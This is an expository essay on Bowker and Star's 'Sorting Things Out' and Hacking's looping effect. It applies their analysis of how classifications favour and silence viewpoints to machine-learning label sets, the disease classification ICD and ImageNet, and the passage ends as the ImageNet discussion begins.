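# Bowker and Star on what classifications favour and silence, and how their analysis is used on machine-learning categories

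## The book and the terms it uses

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) studies how offices, hospitals and governments use categories, codes and forms to classify things and people, and the consequences of doing so. Star (1954–2010) was an American sociologist. Bowker, her partner, works on databases and other information systems and later became a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine. When the book came out, both taught communication at the University of California, San Diego (*Book Reviews*, *College & Research Libraries*, 2000).

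The book draws on sociology, history and information science, and it bases its argument on cases rather than on a theory of how the mind forms concepts. Bowker and Star studied the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of diseases and causes of death that health authorities use worldwide, by reading the archives of the World Health Organization and its predecessors in Geneva. They attended meetings and interviewed nurses to study the Nursing Interventions Classification, a catalogue of nurses' tasks that researchers at the University of Iowa compiled. They also examined the classification of South Africans by race under apartheid and the regime of tests and measurements that governed tuberculosis patients in sanatoria. The tuberculosis chapter relies heavily on two books, one of them Thomas Mann's novel *The Magic Mountain*.

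Bowker and Star's central claim is that every standard and category favours some point of view and silences another. They argue that this is unavoidable and not bad in itself, but that it is still an ethical choice and therefore dangerous.

### Classification systems

A small example can illustrate most of the terms. TensorFlow, a software library for building machine-learning programs, has a beginners' tutorial called *Image classification*. The tutorial comes with 3,670 photographs of flowers in five folders: daisy, dandelion, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The learner uses the folders to train a program to name the flower in a new photograph.

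Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things so that they can then do some kind of work. In the tutorial, the boxes are folders and the work is training the program. Including work in the definition ties the boxes to a purpose. The textbook chapter *The What and Why of Categories* similarly describes a category as a group of things that we treat as the same from some perspective or for some purpose. Whoever makes the category chooses which properties count and which to ignore. Here, a white wild rose in a hedge and a red rose in a florist's bucket go into the same folder, but a florist who had to price them would want two folders.

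Bowker and Star then describe what a classification system would be like in the ideal case. It would have three properties.

- **Consistent principles.** The same kind of rule governs the sorting throughout. One can sort things by origin and descent, as in a family tree, or letters by the date they arrived, or recipes by how often one cooks them. The flower folders follow everyday English names. A botanist sorting by descent would put daisies, dandelions and sunflowers together, since all three belong to one plant family, and roses and tulips elsewhere.
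- **Mutually exclusive categories.** Each thing fits one box and no other. Bowker and Star happen to use flowers too: "A rose is a rose, not a rose sometimes and a daisy other times." A photograph of roses and tulips in the same vase breaks this rule.
- **Completeness.** The system covers everything in its domain. A botanical classifier who meets an unknown plant tries to name it and does not simply ignore it. The five folders have no place for an orchid.

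No working system that Bowker and Star looked at met these requirements, and they doubted that any ever could. People disagree about the principles, misunderstand them or mix several together. A library that follows the Library of Congress scheme may still shelve best sellers for rent separately and lock up rare or pornographic books, without reclassifying any of them. Exclusive categories fail where people disagree about what a thing is, which happens often in medicine, above all with controversial or stigmatised diseases. There can also be reasons to leave a system incomplete. Someone may keep quiet about a new species on a valuable building site, and an office may acknowledge an anomaly but find it too expensive to add to its records.

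Designers of a classification also have to keep it short enough to use while respecting the distinctions that its users draw. Star and Bowker (1998) made this point about the disease list in *Introduction*, an opening essay for a journal issue on classification. A list that did justice to the vocabulary of medical staff around the world would be too long for any physician to use when filling in a form.

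The finding has to be restricted to systems in use, because "odd" and "even" sort the whole numbers by one principle, with no overlaps and nothing left over. The claim that every system for classifying people, diseases or photographs must fall short is a conjecture from a few cases, though counterexamples are hard to think of.

Bowker and Star count as a classification system anything that people consistently call and use as one. A stricter definition might exclude most systems that go by the name. The book distinguishes a classification from a nomenclature, which is an agreed scheme of names. The street names of Paris, for example, come from battles, trees, politicians and intellectuals, with no ordering principle. By a strict test the disease list is a rather confused nomenclature, since it mixes at least four principles of sorting. Yet doctors and statisticians call it a classification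 and treat it as one, and its effects come from that treatment. A system need not have the ideal properties of a classification to qualify, but they remain useful for finding where it has difficulty.

### Standards

In the book, a standard is any set of agreed rules for producing texts or material objects. It spans more than one community or site of activity and persists over time. People use standards to make things work together over distance and across different ways of measuring. The flower photographs, for example, are JPEG files, which any computer can open because camera and software makers follow the same rules for encoding a picture.

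People can build without shared standards. The builders of Chartres had no standard blueprints or stone sizes. Each cathedral town displayed its own measure, a length of metal, at its gates, and travelling master builders calibrated their work to it when they arrived. Bowker and Star note that many cathedrals fell down, though they don't insist that the lack of standards was the reason. A modern housing development could not be built this way, because the pipes, timber, wiring and screws come from different places and have to fit together.

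Agreement alone may not keep a standard in use. Professional bodies, manufacturers' organisations and states often enforce standards. Declaring Esperanto the language of diplomacy, for example, would fail without enforcement or a popular movement.

The best standard does not necessarily win. The usual examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, which displaced Betamax in the United States. A standard can prevail because it builds on equipment that people already own (the "installed base"), because its makers marketed it better at the outset, or because influential early users preferred it. Occasionally the cause is an outright conspiracy, and Bowker and Star cite the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan on the defeat of the gas refrigerator as an example. A standard's success is therefore poor evidence of its merit, whether or not QWERTY and VHS were much worse than their rivals.

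Standards are also hard and expensive to change once they are in place. A poor choice made early can therefore last a long time.

Classifications and standards overlap but are not the same. Some classifications never become standards, such as the piles of paper on a desk that make sense to one person for a few months. Every successful standard, however, brings a classification with it, at least a division between right and wrong ways of doing something. People who follow a standard also tend to add private categories. In Bowker and Star's example, a doctor prescribes exercises three times a day to a patient with back pain. The patient sorts the days into good and bad ones, or working days and holidays, and exercises accordingly.

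The five flower folders began as somebody's way of arranging photographs. Once a tutorial distributes them and learners in many places train programs on them, they come close to being a standard. Anyone could add orchids in a few minutes, but their results would no longer be comparable with everybody else's.

### Infrastructure

Bowker and Star extend the word "infrastructure" beyond roads and cables to the forms, codes, databases and standards on which other work depends. They are mainly interested in the fact that people stop noticing these things. According to the book's first chapter, *Some Tricks of the Trade in Analyzing Classification*, good, usable systems disappear almost by definition, and the easier they are to use, the harder they are to see. For example, few people who switch on a reading lamp think of the standards and manuals behind it.

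Bowker and Star take a fuller definition from earlier work by Star and Karen Ruhleder. Infrastructure sits inside other structures and technologies. It supports a task without anyone having to reassemble it each time, and it reaches beyond a single event or place. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they become members of a group, and it shapes and reflects the group's habits. It embodies standards and grows on top of what was there before. Optical fibres, for example, run along old railway lines. It becomes visible when it breaks. Because it is large and layered, people repair or change it piece by piece, never all at once from above.

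On this account, whether something is infrastructure depends on who is using it and when. Star and Bowker's example, quoted in New Alphabet School's *Scaffolding, Hard and Soft*, is a railway engineer, who can treat the track as infrastructure when travelling as a passenger but works on it on other days. What serves as infrastructure for one person may also be an obstacle for another. Star and Ruhleder (1994), in *Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure*, studied a computer system built for a scattered community of geneticists. Users reported high satisfaction with the system and its interface, yet many had trouble signing on and using it, sometimes because they lacked resources.

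Bowker and Star call their method infrastructural inversion. They examine the forms, codes and standards that normally go unnoticed and ask what these cause. They take an example from the sociologist Howard Becker's work on art. Concerts last about three hours, and the shifts of ticket takers and parking attendants, the union agreements and the rental of the hall all depend on that length. A composer may write an eight-hour piece, but staging it means rearranging everything else, so such pieces are rarely performed. A history of music that mentioned only composers and their ideas would miss one reason why pieces are the length they are.

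### Classifiers, labels and ground truth

In machine learning a classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. Most classifiers of the kind in the flower tutorial come from supervised learning, which means learning from examples that already carry the right answer. Overdorf and Schwartz (2020), in *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, give the standard description. The algorithm looks for a function

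g : X → Y

where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of labels, and it has N examples to go on, the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). For the flowers, each x is a photograph, which the computer holds as a grid of numbers for the colours of its pixels, and each y is the name of the folder that the photograph came from. Y has five members. This fixed list of possible answers is the label set.

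Training usually goes as follows. The program takes a photograph and computes a score s for each of the five labels. It turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₅))

so that the five probabilities always add up to 1. It then compares them with the answer on file. If the photograph came from the roses folder and the program gave "roses" a probability of 0.6, a common measure of error, −ln p, comes to about 0.51; at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. The program adjusts its internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to more photographs. After many rounds it can give an answer for photographs it has never processed, normally the label with the highest probability.

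The answers on file are called "ground truth". TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026) describes it as the label on each training example that gives the model the right answer, and adds that obtaining and trusting such labels is much less simple than the definition. Each label records the decision of an annotator, a person or model that assigns labels to data, though the phrase "ground truth" suggests a fact about the flower. If an annotator has put peonies in the roses folder, the program learns that peonies are roses, and a test that uses the same annotator's labels will mark that answer correct.

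Developers often give the same items to several annotators and measure how much they agree. Google PAIR, a Google group that publishes guidance on designing AI products, calls this inter-labeler reliability in its glossary. High agreement is good evidence that annotators apply the categories in the same way, but weak evidence that the categories themselves are sound, since every annotator chose from the same list. For example, five annotators limited to the five flower names might all label an orchid a tulip.

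Work on machine-learning categories often uses two other terms, schema and benchmark. A schema is the set of fields and permitted values that a database or reporting form uses to record things. A schema for the flower photographs might have one field for the flower, with five permitted values, and another for the date. If it has no field for the place, nobody can later sort the photographs by country. A benchmark is a shared set of test items, with accepted answers and a scoring rule, that developers use to compare systems. Someone could hold back 500 of the photographs and publish the share that each program labels correctly. Larger benchmarks group their items under a list of subjects, skills or hazards, called the benchmark taxonomy, and report a score for each heading.

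A classifier's label set is a classification system in Bowker and Star's sense, a set of boxes into which a program puts things so that some work can follow, such as captioning a photograph or removing an account. Overdorf and Schwartz, who write about the detection of fake accounts on social media, go further and argue that classifiers often act as taxonomies that nobody has consciously designed. A taxonomist and a learning algorithm both start from labelled examples and divide up new cases by their similarities and differences. They concede that the two work differently, since the weights of a neural network look nothing like a botanist's key. The point about labels still holds, because the network's output is always one of five words that a person chose before training began.

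A function, by definition, gives exactly one output for every input, so a classifier of this kind formally has mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage, whatever the photographs contain. A person sorting prints into five folders would stop at the vase of mixed flowers, and would probably set the orchid aside and ask about it. The program returns one label for each, in the same form as its label for a plain photograph of a daisy.

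## The claim that every category favours one view and silences another

Bowker and Star's central claim is that each standard and each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", where to valorise a view is to give it value or standing. They call this inescapable but still an ethical choice, "not bad, but dangerous". A program that files an orchid under tulips is a small example of what they describe.

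Some of Bowker and Star's examples are easy to accept. The US immigration service classified some races and classes as desirable residents, and its quotas favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe over people from Africa and South America, especially the poor. Schools that sort students by standardised tests reward some skills and make others invisible. Bowker and Star maintain that slow, collective choices that look harmless also carry moral weight, such as the American preference for VHS over Betamax or the standardisation of farm seed.

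"Inescapable" and "choice" are compatible because they apply to different things. Whoever draws up a list of categories has to drop some distinctions but can usually decide which, just as a city council cannot fund every project but can decide which ones to leave out.

A shorter version of the claim is that every classification reinforces some distinctions and erases others. Replacing points of view with distinctions is reasonable, because a point of view on a subject is partly a sense of which differences matter. In Bowker and Star's example, traffic lights depend on the difference between red, yellow and green, while blind pedestrians need a difference in sound. The word "reinforces" usefully adds that classifying people can strengthen the distinctions between them. Once a form has separate boxes for two groups, offices count them separately, budget for them separately and go on asking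 about the difference. But the paraphrase is weaker than the original claim because it leaves out the people who hold the views, and a classification can erase a distinction that nobody wanted without silencing anyone.

### Three readings

On a logical reading, the claim means that anyone who puts two different things in one category, and records only the category, can no longer tell them apart. This holds even for "odd" and "even", which meet all the ideal conditions for a classification. Someone who knows only that a number is odd does not know whether it is 3 or 5. The only way to avoid this loss is to give every distinguishable thing its own category, which produces a list rather than a classification.

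On the social reading, what gets lost is mostly what powerful people do not need or what is inconvenient to record. This follows from the logical reading only with two further premises. Somebody must need the lost distinction and have no other good way of recording it, and the decision about what to keep must depend on influence or on how inconvenient a distinction is to record. Neither premise is a matter of logic, and either can be false. For example, the periodic table has one box for carbon, which hides the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14. Archaeologists, who date bones by measuring carbon-14, are not silenced by this because they use a table of isotopes instead.

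Particular cases support both premises. Bowker and Star describe a study by Star and Elihu Gerson of how a health insurance company classified medical procedures. Doctors wanted the finest possible categories so that they could bill for each procedure separately. Data entry staff and hospital administrators wanted a few broad ones, which were quicker to use. Outsiders received only the forms and a codebook, so they knew nothing of the conflict. In another case, convenience limited the original international list of diseases to about 200 entries, the most that would fit on the census sheets of the time.

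Detailed categories do not always help the people in them, however. Bowker and Star observe that the people with the most power and discretion at work have the loosest descriptions of what they do. A detailed description lets an employer check up on someone. Their own material shows that people are sometimes better off without a category, although the word "silences" suggests that having one is always better.

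On the ethical reading, someone is also responsible for the choice. This requires that the people who made the classification had alternatives and could foresee at least some of its effects, and that those effects matter to somebody. These conditions are plausibly met when a committee votes on a list, but much less clearly when a standard develops over decades. Bowker and Star write that no one controls infrastructure or has the power to change it centrally. They borrow the phrase "collective moral passages" from the philosopher Kathryn Addelson for choices that a society makes without any one person deciding, and they admit that we have a poor vocabulary for discussing them.

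One of their hypothetical cases illustrates all three readings. Two clerks enter records into the same medical database. One considers abortion a crime and leaves it out, while the other considers it a routine procedure and includes it. A third person then uses the database to compile figures on how common abortion is, for a court case about legalising it. The loss is logical because a missing record may mean either that there was no abortion or that a clerk left it out. It is also social because it follows the clerks' opinions, and the court's decision may affect a great many people. But it is hard to say who is to blame, since each clerk acted sensibly given their own beliefs. The best candidate is whoever designed the database without saying what belonged in it.

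### What a form loses: a worked example

In an invented example, 100 people describe themselves in five different ways, used by 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 of them. An office has to decide which boxes to print on its form.

Information theory gives a way to measure the loss. If p is the share of people who give a certain description, then learning that a person gives it supplies −log₂ p bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Rare descriptions supply more information, 4.64 bits for a member of the group of 4 against 0.74 for a member of the group of 60. The average over all 100 people is

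H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.06 log₂ 0.06 + 0.04 log₂ 0.04) ≈ 1.67 bits.

Suppose the office prints boxes for the two largest groups and an "other" box for the remaining 20 people. Readers of the form know how the 80 people in the two largest groups describe themselves. For anyone in "other", they know only that the three smaller groups are in the proportion 10 to 6 to 4. Their remaining uncertainty averages 1.49 bits for each person in that box, or 0.30 bits per person across all 100.

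Suppose instead that the office merges the two largest groups and gives each small group its own box. Readers then lose an average of 0.81 bits of information about each of the 80 people in the merged box, or 0.65 bits per person across all 100. This form loses more than twice as much information as the other, even though it has four boxes and the other has three.

| Size of group | Bits lost per person with an "other" box | Bits lost per person with the two largest groups merged |
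|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 people | 0.30 | 0.65 |

By this measure, the form with "other" loses the least information of the 25 ways to sort five groups into three boxes. But all of that loss falls on the 20 people in the small groups. The loss is also uneven inside the merged box, at 2 bits for each member of the group of 20 and only 0.42 for each member of the group of 60. In any shared box, the smaller a group's share, the more information is lost about each of its members.

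So small groups can lose the most without anyone wishing them harm. An unprejudiced analyst who wanted only to keep as much information as possible in three boxes would choose the form with "other". This supports the part of the social reading that concerns convenience. It also means that an uneven loss is poor evidence that power was at work. Showing that would require other evidence, such as the minutes of the meeting that settled the form.

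The calculation treats all distinctions as equally important, which they rarely are. If the four people in the smallest group need a different medicine from everyone else, 2.32 bits is a bad measure of how the form affects them.

### Convergence

Bowker and Star argue that the world often changes while people classify it. This makes these losses harder to notice, because people and practices may change to fit a category until it looks like a plain description of them. Bowker and Star call this convergence. Elizabeth Lorbeer, a medical librarian who reviewed their book in 2000, placed near its centre the idea that using classifications pushes people towards standardising the physical world.

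Bowker and Star's main example is a hypothetical health system that classifies all diseases purely by physiology. The system designs its examinations to record only physical signs, and it offers only physical treatments. Under these conditions, they argue, schizophrenia can only be the result of a chemical imbalance in the brain, and it becomes impossible to think or act otherwise.

The last step does not follow. The argument shows that the system's records will contain nothing that counts against a chemical cause, but not that the chemical explanation is wrong or that there is another cause. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Taking Bad Arguments Seriously*, described the dispute without taking sides. Most research scientists believed that schizophrenia was a biochemical, neurological or genetic disorder. A minority of critics held that psychiatry and society produced the way its symptoms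 develop and appear, though they did not deny that the patients were in a terrible state. Records that include only physical signs cannot settle that question for either side.

In the psychiatric example only the records need to change, but a label can also change the thing it describes and so become true. According to Bowker and Star, once a film has an X rating, its director has a strong incentive to make it really X-rated. Similarly, once a house has a notice condemning it, people feel free to wreck it.

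The difference affects how people can check a category. Evidence from outside the health system could expose a one-sided record. But inspecting the house again would only confirm that it was a wreck, so the inspector would need to know its condition before the notice went up.

People do not always move towards the label, either. A studio that wants a wide audience will cut scenes until its film earns a milder rating. People can also fit a category only on paper. An American academic told Bowker and Star how she and her psychoanalyst chose a diagnosis for her insurance forms each year. It had to sound serious enough to justify long treatment without harming her if it leaked. They settled on "obsessive-compulsive" because, she joked, no academic would ever suffer for that label. The insurer's statistics then included another case of the disorder, although she had not changed.

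Star, Bowker and Neumann give a fuller account in *Transparency At Different Levels of Scale* (1997). They define convergence as a double process in which information tools and social groups come to fit each other. The groups make the tools, and sharing the tools helps hold the groups together.

The International Classification of Diseases shows how this works over a century. Medical schools trained doctors to use the list, and doctors then used it in accounts, patient histories and death certificates. As their practice came to support more detail, the list grew and became more useful to epidemiologists. It also spread with Western medicine to poorer countries, where critics complained that it did not represent their own diseases. But wherever Western medicine is fully in place, Star and colleagues write, the list gives the best description of disease. It fits acupuncture much less well,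 because acupuncture works with imbalances of forces in the body and has no category of disease as such.

They also give the example of official occupational statistics, in which England and France divide their populations into different socio-professional categories. Epidemiologists use their own country's categories to track stress, sociologists build surveys around them and governments direct policies at them, which makes the groups more real and easier to identify. Star and colleagues conclude that one can hardly separate the question of whether stress is distributed differently in the two countries from the categories each country uses to count it.

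Bowker and Star insist that convergence is never inevitable. People belong to several groups at once. They may have good reasons not to fit into one of them, or its members may keep them out. Convergence can also go too far. One researcher, who relied almost entirely on her contacts and journal subscriptions to keep up with her field, remarked that she would probably never know if these had gaps.

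When a category does collapse, it may leave little trace. After "hysteria" went out of medical fashion, doctors divided the people who would once have been given that diagnosis among many other diagnoses. Bowker and Star note that these people no longer saw the same doctors and could not learn from one another what hysteria was.

### Hacking on people who change in response

Hacking (2006) gave a similar account, covering only people, in *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy. Investigators classify people, for example as geniuses or potential suicides, and suppose that they are studying a fixed group. But the classification affects how those people live and understand themselves, so they are no longer quite the same kind of people, and the investigators have to revise what they know about them. Hacking called this the looping effect.

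The clearest example is multiple personality. Around 1970, after some sensational cases, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people started to show the symptoms. At first these were what doctors expected, but they grew steadily more bizarre. Early patients had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists made this part of the standard description, and therapists encouraged patients to produce more. They also blamed the disorder on forgotten sexual abuse in childhood, and patients recovered memories that fit this explanation. In 1986 Hacking wrote that people with multiple personality could never have their own bars, as gay people do, but in 1991 he visited such a bar.

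This took more than a name. Hacking lists five interacting elements: the classification, the people, the institutions (here clinics, annual meetings and television talk shows), the experts, and the knowledge that experts and the public believe they have. Their importance varies from case to case. An Ontario doctor who rejected the diagnosis would ask a patient to show her health insurance card and say that he was treating only the person named on it. Such a patient would probably have become a very different kind of person from one whose doctor accepted the diagnosis.

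Convergence and looping overlap, but they lead to different expectations. If people converge on a category, it should fit them better over time. In a loop, people may fit the category for a while and then change beyond it, so that experts have to revise it. Patients with multiple personality did both, first producing the expected two or three personalities and then many more. Hacking admitted that this was an easy case, because the disorder existed only at a certain time and place, and sceptics already suspected that it was not quite real.

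Autism is a harder case, and for it Hacking separated two statements. The first is that there were no people of a certain kind before a certain date and many afterwards. The second is that before that date this was "not a way to be a person", meaning that people did not experience themselves, or deal with their families and employers, in that way. He thought both statements were true of multiple personality between 1955 and 1985. Of high-functioning autism between 1950 and 2000, he thought the first was absolutely false and the second true. The condition had been there all along, but living as a high-functioning autistic person became possible only after doctors had diagnosed autism and some of the children had grown up and learned to cope. So a category may be recent and change people's lives, and still describe something that nobody invented.

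Counting cases does not always distinguish between these possibilities. *Making Up People*, the shorter version of the lecture in the London Review of Books, cites a survey in Camberwell, London, that found 4.5 autistic children in every 10,000. American surveys reported in 2006 found 57. Either autism had become more common, or doctors had widened the definition and were looking harder. Obesity, by contrast, had clearly become far more common all over the world.

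### Whether the claim is trivial or impossible to refute

A critic could accept all these cases and still object that the general claim is trivial. On the logical reading it is, and no archival research is needed to establish it. But a writer may prove the claim on the logical reading, where it holds for every category, and then wrongly rely on it on the social reading, which needs evidence. For example, the five flower folders hide the difference between wild roses and florists' roses, but it would be odd to conclude that they silence anyone.

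Hacking discussed a similar problem with the phrase "social construction", and compared its spread among academics to that of cancer cells. He thought such talk was mainly useful for raising consciousness, by showing that something people take for granted could have been otherwise. By that test, whether Bowker and Star's claim is worth making depends on the audience. Telling programmers that the tutorial's choice of flowers was arbitrary achieves nothing, since they already know it. But a doctor may be surprised to learn that the number of recognised causes of death once depended on the size of a sheet of paper.

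A more serious objection is that no evidence could count against the claim. If a category fits people badly, a defender can say that it silences them. If it fits them well, the defender can say that they may have come to fit it, and if nobody complains, that the silencing may have worked.

An investigator should say in advance which distinction is missing, who needs it, and what evidence would show that the suspicion is wrong. Convergence can be made testable in the same way. If a category changes people, the groups it separates should grow further apart after it comes into use, and more so in places that use it than in places that do not. If the groups differ just as much where nobody has heard of the category, convergence does not explain the difference. For England and France, a researcher could start with a measure of stress that takes no account of occupation, such as days of sick leave,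 and then sort the same people by each country's categories in turn. The comparison would be imperfect because sick leave has rules of its own, but it would be better than treating the question as unanswerable.

### Real kinds and the pragmatist reply

Some categories seem to reflect the world rather than anybody's point of view. Hacking traces the modern version of this idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who distinguished "real Kinds" from finite ones. Horses have countless features in common, as do samples of phosphorus, but white things have little in common besides their colour.

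Later realists tried to say what makes a kind real. Saul Kripke revived the old idea that a kind has an essence, which for gold is being the element with atomic number 79. Richard Boyd proposed a looser account that suits biology better. He held that a kind is a cluster of properties kept together by some mechanism, as common descent and interbreeding do for a species. On either account, sorting by real kinds is useful because someone who learns a new fact about one sample of phosphorus can expect it to hold for the next, whereas they can learn little about other white things from studying one of them.

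This is a good objection to the social reading when people apply it to everything. Nobody's influence explains why gold and lead are classified separately. Bowker and Star's own example of a 1996 newspaper report also supports the objection. Its headline announced that there was no such thing as a rodent. DNA researchers had concluded that the 2,000 or so species of rodent did not share a common ancestor, but fossil specialists disagreed. Bowker and Star use the story to show that names have practical consequences, and they remark that biologists who divide animals into many species have often included people who wanted a species named after them. But later studies with more genes and more species put the guinea pig back among the rodents, so the dispute had an answer that did not depend on what anyone wanted.

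The objection does not affect the ethical reading, because even where real kinds exist, somebody has to decide which of them to put on a form, and for what purpose. It is also relevant only to categories that are real kinds, and it is often doubtful that categories of people are. Hacking thought that some classifications were more natural than others but that there was no clear class of natural kinds. Autistic people share a wide range of characteristics, many of them still unknown, which brings autism close to one of Mill's real Kinds. Overweight people have little in common except their weight, though a subgroup whose obesity had a distinct biological cause might also come close. Whether a given category is natural therefore has to be determined case by case.

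Bowker and Star ask what classification systems do. They say that they do not stand outside the systems, and they mostly decline to rule on whether the systems match a "real" or "constructed" nature. They follow the American pragmatists, who judged ideas by their consequences, and in particular the sociologists W. I. and Dorothy Thomas, who held that what people perceive as real is real in its consequences. If people believe a woman is a witch, and have an elaborate procedure for identifying witches, witchcraft has real consequences for her, perhaps death at the stake.

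This stance helps researchers by directing attention to practice as well as to rules. In early nineteenth-century England, many crimes carried the death penalty, from stealing a loaf of bread upward. Because the penalties were so severe, few juries would impose them, and executions fell even as the code grew harsher. A historian who read only the statutes would conclude that executions had risen, and someone who studied a classification only from its manual could make a similar mistake about its effects.

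The pragmatist stance is less helpful for deciding what to do. The best reason to abolish a procedure for identifying witches is that there are no witches, which is a fact about the accused rather than about the court's beliefs. Bowker and Star leave some room for such facts when they adopt the French sociologist Bruno Latour's definition of reality as "that which resists". Hacking is more explicit. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that far more depends on what things are called than on what they are, and says his own sense of reality is too strong for him to agree.

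Patricia Ross, a philosopher who reviewed Bowker and Star in 2000, thought the label "social constructivism" described the book only roughly. She was persuaded by its argument that doctors naturally recognise diseases by their resemblance to typical cases, but that the disease list, for bureaucratic reasons, makes diseases look like natural kinds with sharp boundaries. A realist can accept this, since some natural kinds can exist without every neat list being a list of them.

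### Choosing between classifications

The claim that every classification favours some point of view gives no reason, by itself, to prefer one classification to another. It applies to the folders of flowers as much as to the immigration quotas. Ross had a related worry that such a sweeping project might produce no solid conclusions of practical use. She pointed out that by 2000 philosophers of science had largely stopped looking for one general account of explanation and were working on separate accounts for biology and the social sciences. She still decided that Bowker and Star had drawn important lessons, chiefly that one has to study how people actually assign things to categories. That is good advice about where to look, but it gives no way to judge which of two classifications is better.

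Bowker and Star judge a classification by what it does to the people who live with it. They also recommend that classifications be flexible and keep traces of how they were made, and that users know about their political side. This is enough to condemn the immigration quotas, but not to choose between two schemes that hurt different people.

The office with the invented form has this problem, because it has to decide what it cares about before it can say which form is better. The form with "other" loses less information on average, and fewer people lose anything under it, 20 against 80 under the merged form. But the merged form keeps three of the five descriptions intact, while the form with "other" keeps two. The most any one person loses is also smaller under the merged form, at 2 bits against 2.32.

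## Tracing where a set of labels came from

Most people who use a classification did not choose its categories, and if anyone recorded the reasons for them, the records are somewhere else. Bowker and Star recover such reasons by infrastructural inversion, and they group the things to look for under four themes: ubiquity, materiality, the indeterminacy of the past, and practical politics. These themes can easily be turned into a checklist for machine learning, though Bowker and Star did not write one.

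| Theme | What to find out about a label set | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | Which other classifications and standards it depends on | Imported word lists, citations, file formats, contest rules |
| Materiality | Which physical and technical limits shaped it | Blank forms, annotation screens, sources of the data, time and pay per item |
| Indeterminacy of the past | What the categories meant to their makers, and whose accounts are missing | Old versions, readme files, the makers' own articles, interviews |
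| Practical politics | Who argued over the list, who decided, and what they left out | Minutes, letters, contracts, instructions to annotators |

Ubiquity means that classifications are everywhere and that each is connected to others. Some never appear in print. The sociologist Howard Becker learned from a relative at an airline that its desk clerks called a furious customer "an irate". When he later had trouble with the same airline, he phoned and calmly said that he was an irate. The clerk was flustered, and the rest of the call went smoothly.

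Materiality covers paper, plugs, screens and software, and for a set of photographs it includes their source. In 2016 two researchers reported that a program could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, recount how two critics, Bergstrom and West, examined the labels. The criminals' pictures were mugshots, and the others came from a professional networking site. People generally smile for a profile picture and not for a mugshot, so the critics argued that the program was detecting smiles.

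The past is indeterminate in that people keep revising it. Some historians describe a period only in the categories people used at the time, while others apply categories established by later research. Bowker and Star want to use both, because the older categories show what the makers of a classification thought they were doing, and the later ones can show patterns the makers could not see.

Practical politics concerns how people settled on a list and decided what it would leave visible. Bowker and Star expect that a group of people argued over the details, and that later users forgot the argument once the result was built into software or printed on a form.

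*Bringing the People Back In* (2020), a research agenda for machine learning, adopts infrastructural inversion by name. It proposes to study how the makers of data sets describe and justify their decisions, the conditions in which the best-known benchmarks were created, and the routines that now govern how data is collected and labelled. It also proposes to study who cites the leading data sets and which institutions support them, because users as well as makers help a data set become standard.

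### The list of diseases

The International Classification of Diseases grew out of the need to compare deaths across borders. In the nineteenth century, people and the microbes they carried began to cross borders faster and in larger numbers. On the slower journey from Mecca by horse or camel, anyone infected would have fallen ill on the way. Ships that had called at ports on the way back therefore had to wait in quarantine until any infection would have shown. The wait was expensive, and a black market in clean bills of health soon appeared. Governments wanted to know who was dying of what, and where. Jacques Bertillon, head of statistics for the city of Paris, drew up a list of causes of death in the 1890s, and in 1900 an international conference adopted a version with 179 entries. Committees have revised the list roughly every ten years since.

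According to Bowker and Star, the size of the census sheets limited the original list, which answers the question about materiality. This explanation is plausible, and someone could check it by measuring the sheets and seeing whether the list grew when offices got better equipment. The conference of 1900 also adopted a short list of 35 causes, which suggests that offices differed in how much detail they could handle.

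In studying the practical politics of classification, Bowker and Star found that users wanted incompatible things. A public health official needs to hear about a single case of plague, but a statistician can ignore it. A surgeon may treat cancer as a local growth to cut out before it spreads, while another specialist treats it as a disorder of the whole immune system. To count stillbirths separately from infant deaths, a committee had to decide when life begins, using the number of attempted breaths and the child's weight. In the records of such decisions, Bowker and Star found overlapping schemes held together by an overworked international bureaucracy, rather than a steady growth of agreement.

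The list alone does not explain the figures that come out of it. A doctor may write more than one cause on a death certificate, and a statistical office then has to decide which to count. A manual of 1927 on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, and Bowker and Star report that these allowed 34 million combinations. That is the number of possible pairs:

8,300 × 8,299 / 2 ≈ 34.4 million

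With three causes on a certificate, there would be about 95 billion possible combinations. Complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and most doctors found the task boring and clinically unimportant. Bowker and Star use this example to argue against the idea that an information system should keep every distinction and let people reopen the arguments later.

Doctors filled in death certificates in whatever way was practicable. Studies found that doctors had favourite categories, that these varied by region, and that autopsies often contradicted the cause on the form. In some countries the doctor fills in a public certificate for the funeral director and an anonymous one for the health department, so a death from syphilis can be recorded as heart failure on the copy the family will read. Anyone tracing an old figure for heart disease therefore needs the certificates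 and the coding rules as well as the list of categories.

### From a dictionary to fourteen million photographs

The best-known attempt to trace a label set in machine learning is *Excavating AI* (2019), by the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, who call their method an archaeology of data sets. Their main case was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li first presented in 2009. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), it then held over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories, while commonly used collections had a few tens of thousands of images at most. It eventually grew to over 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

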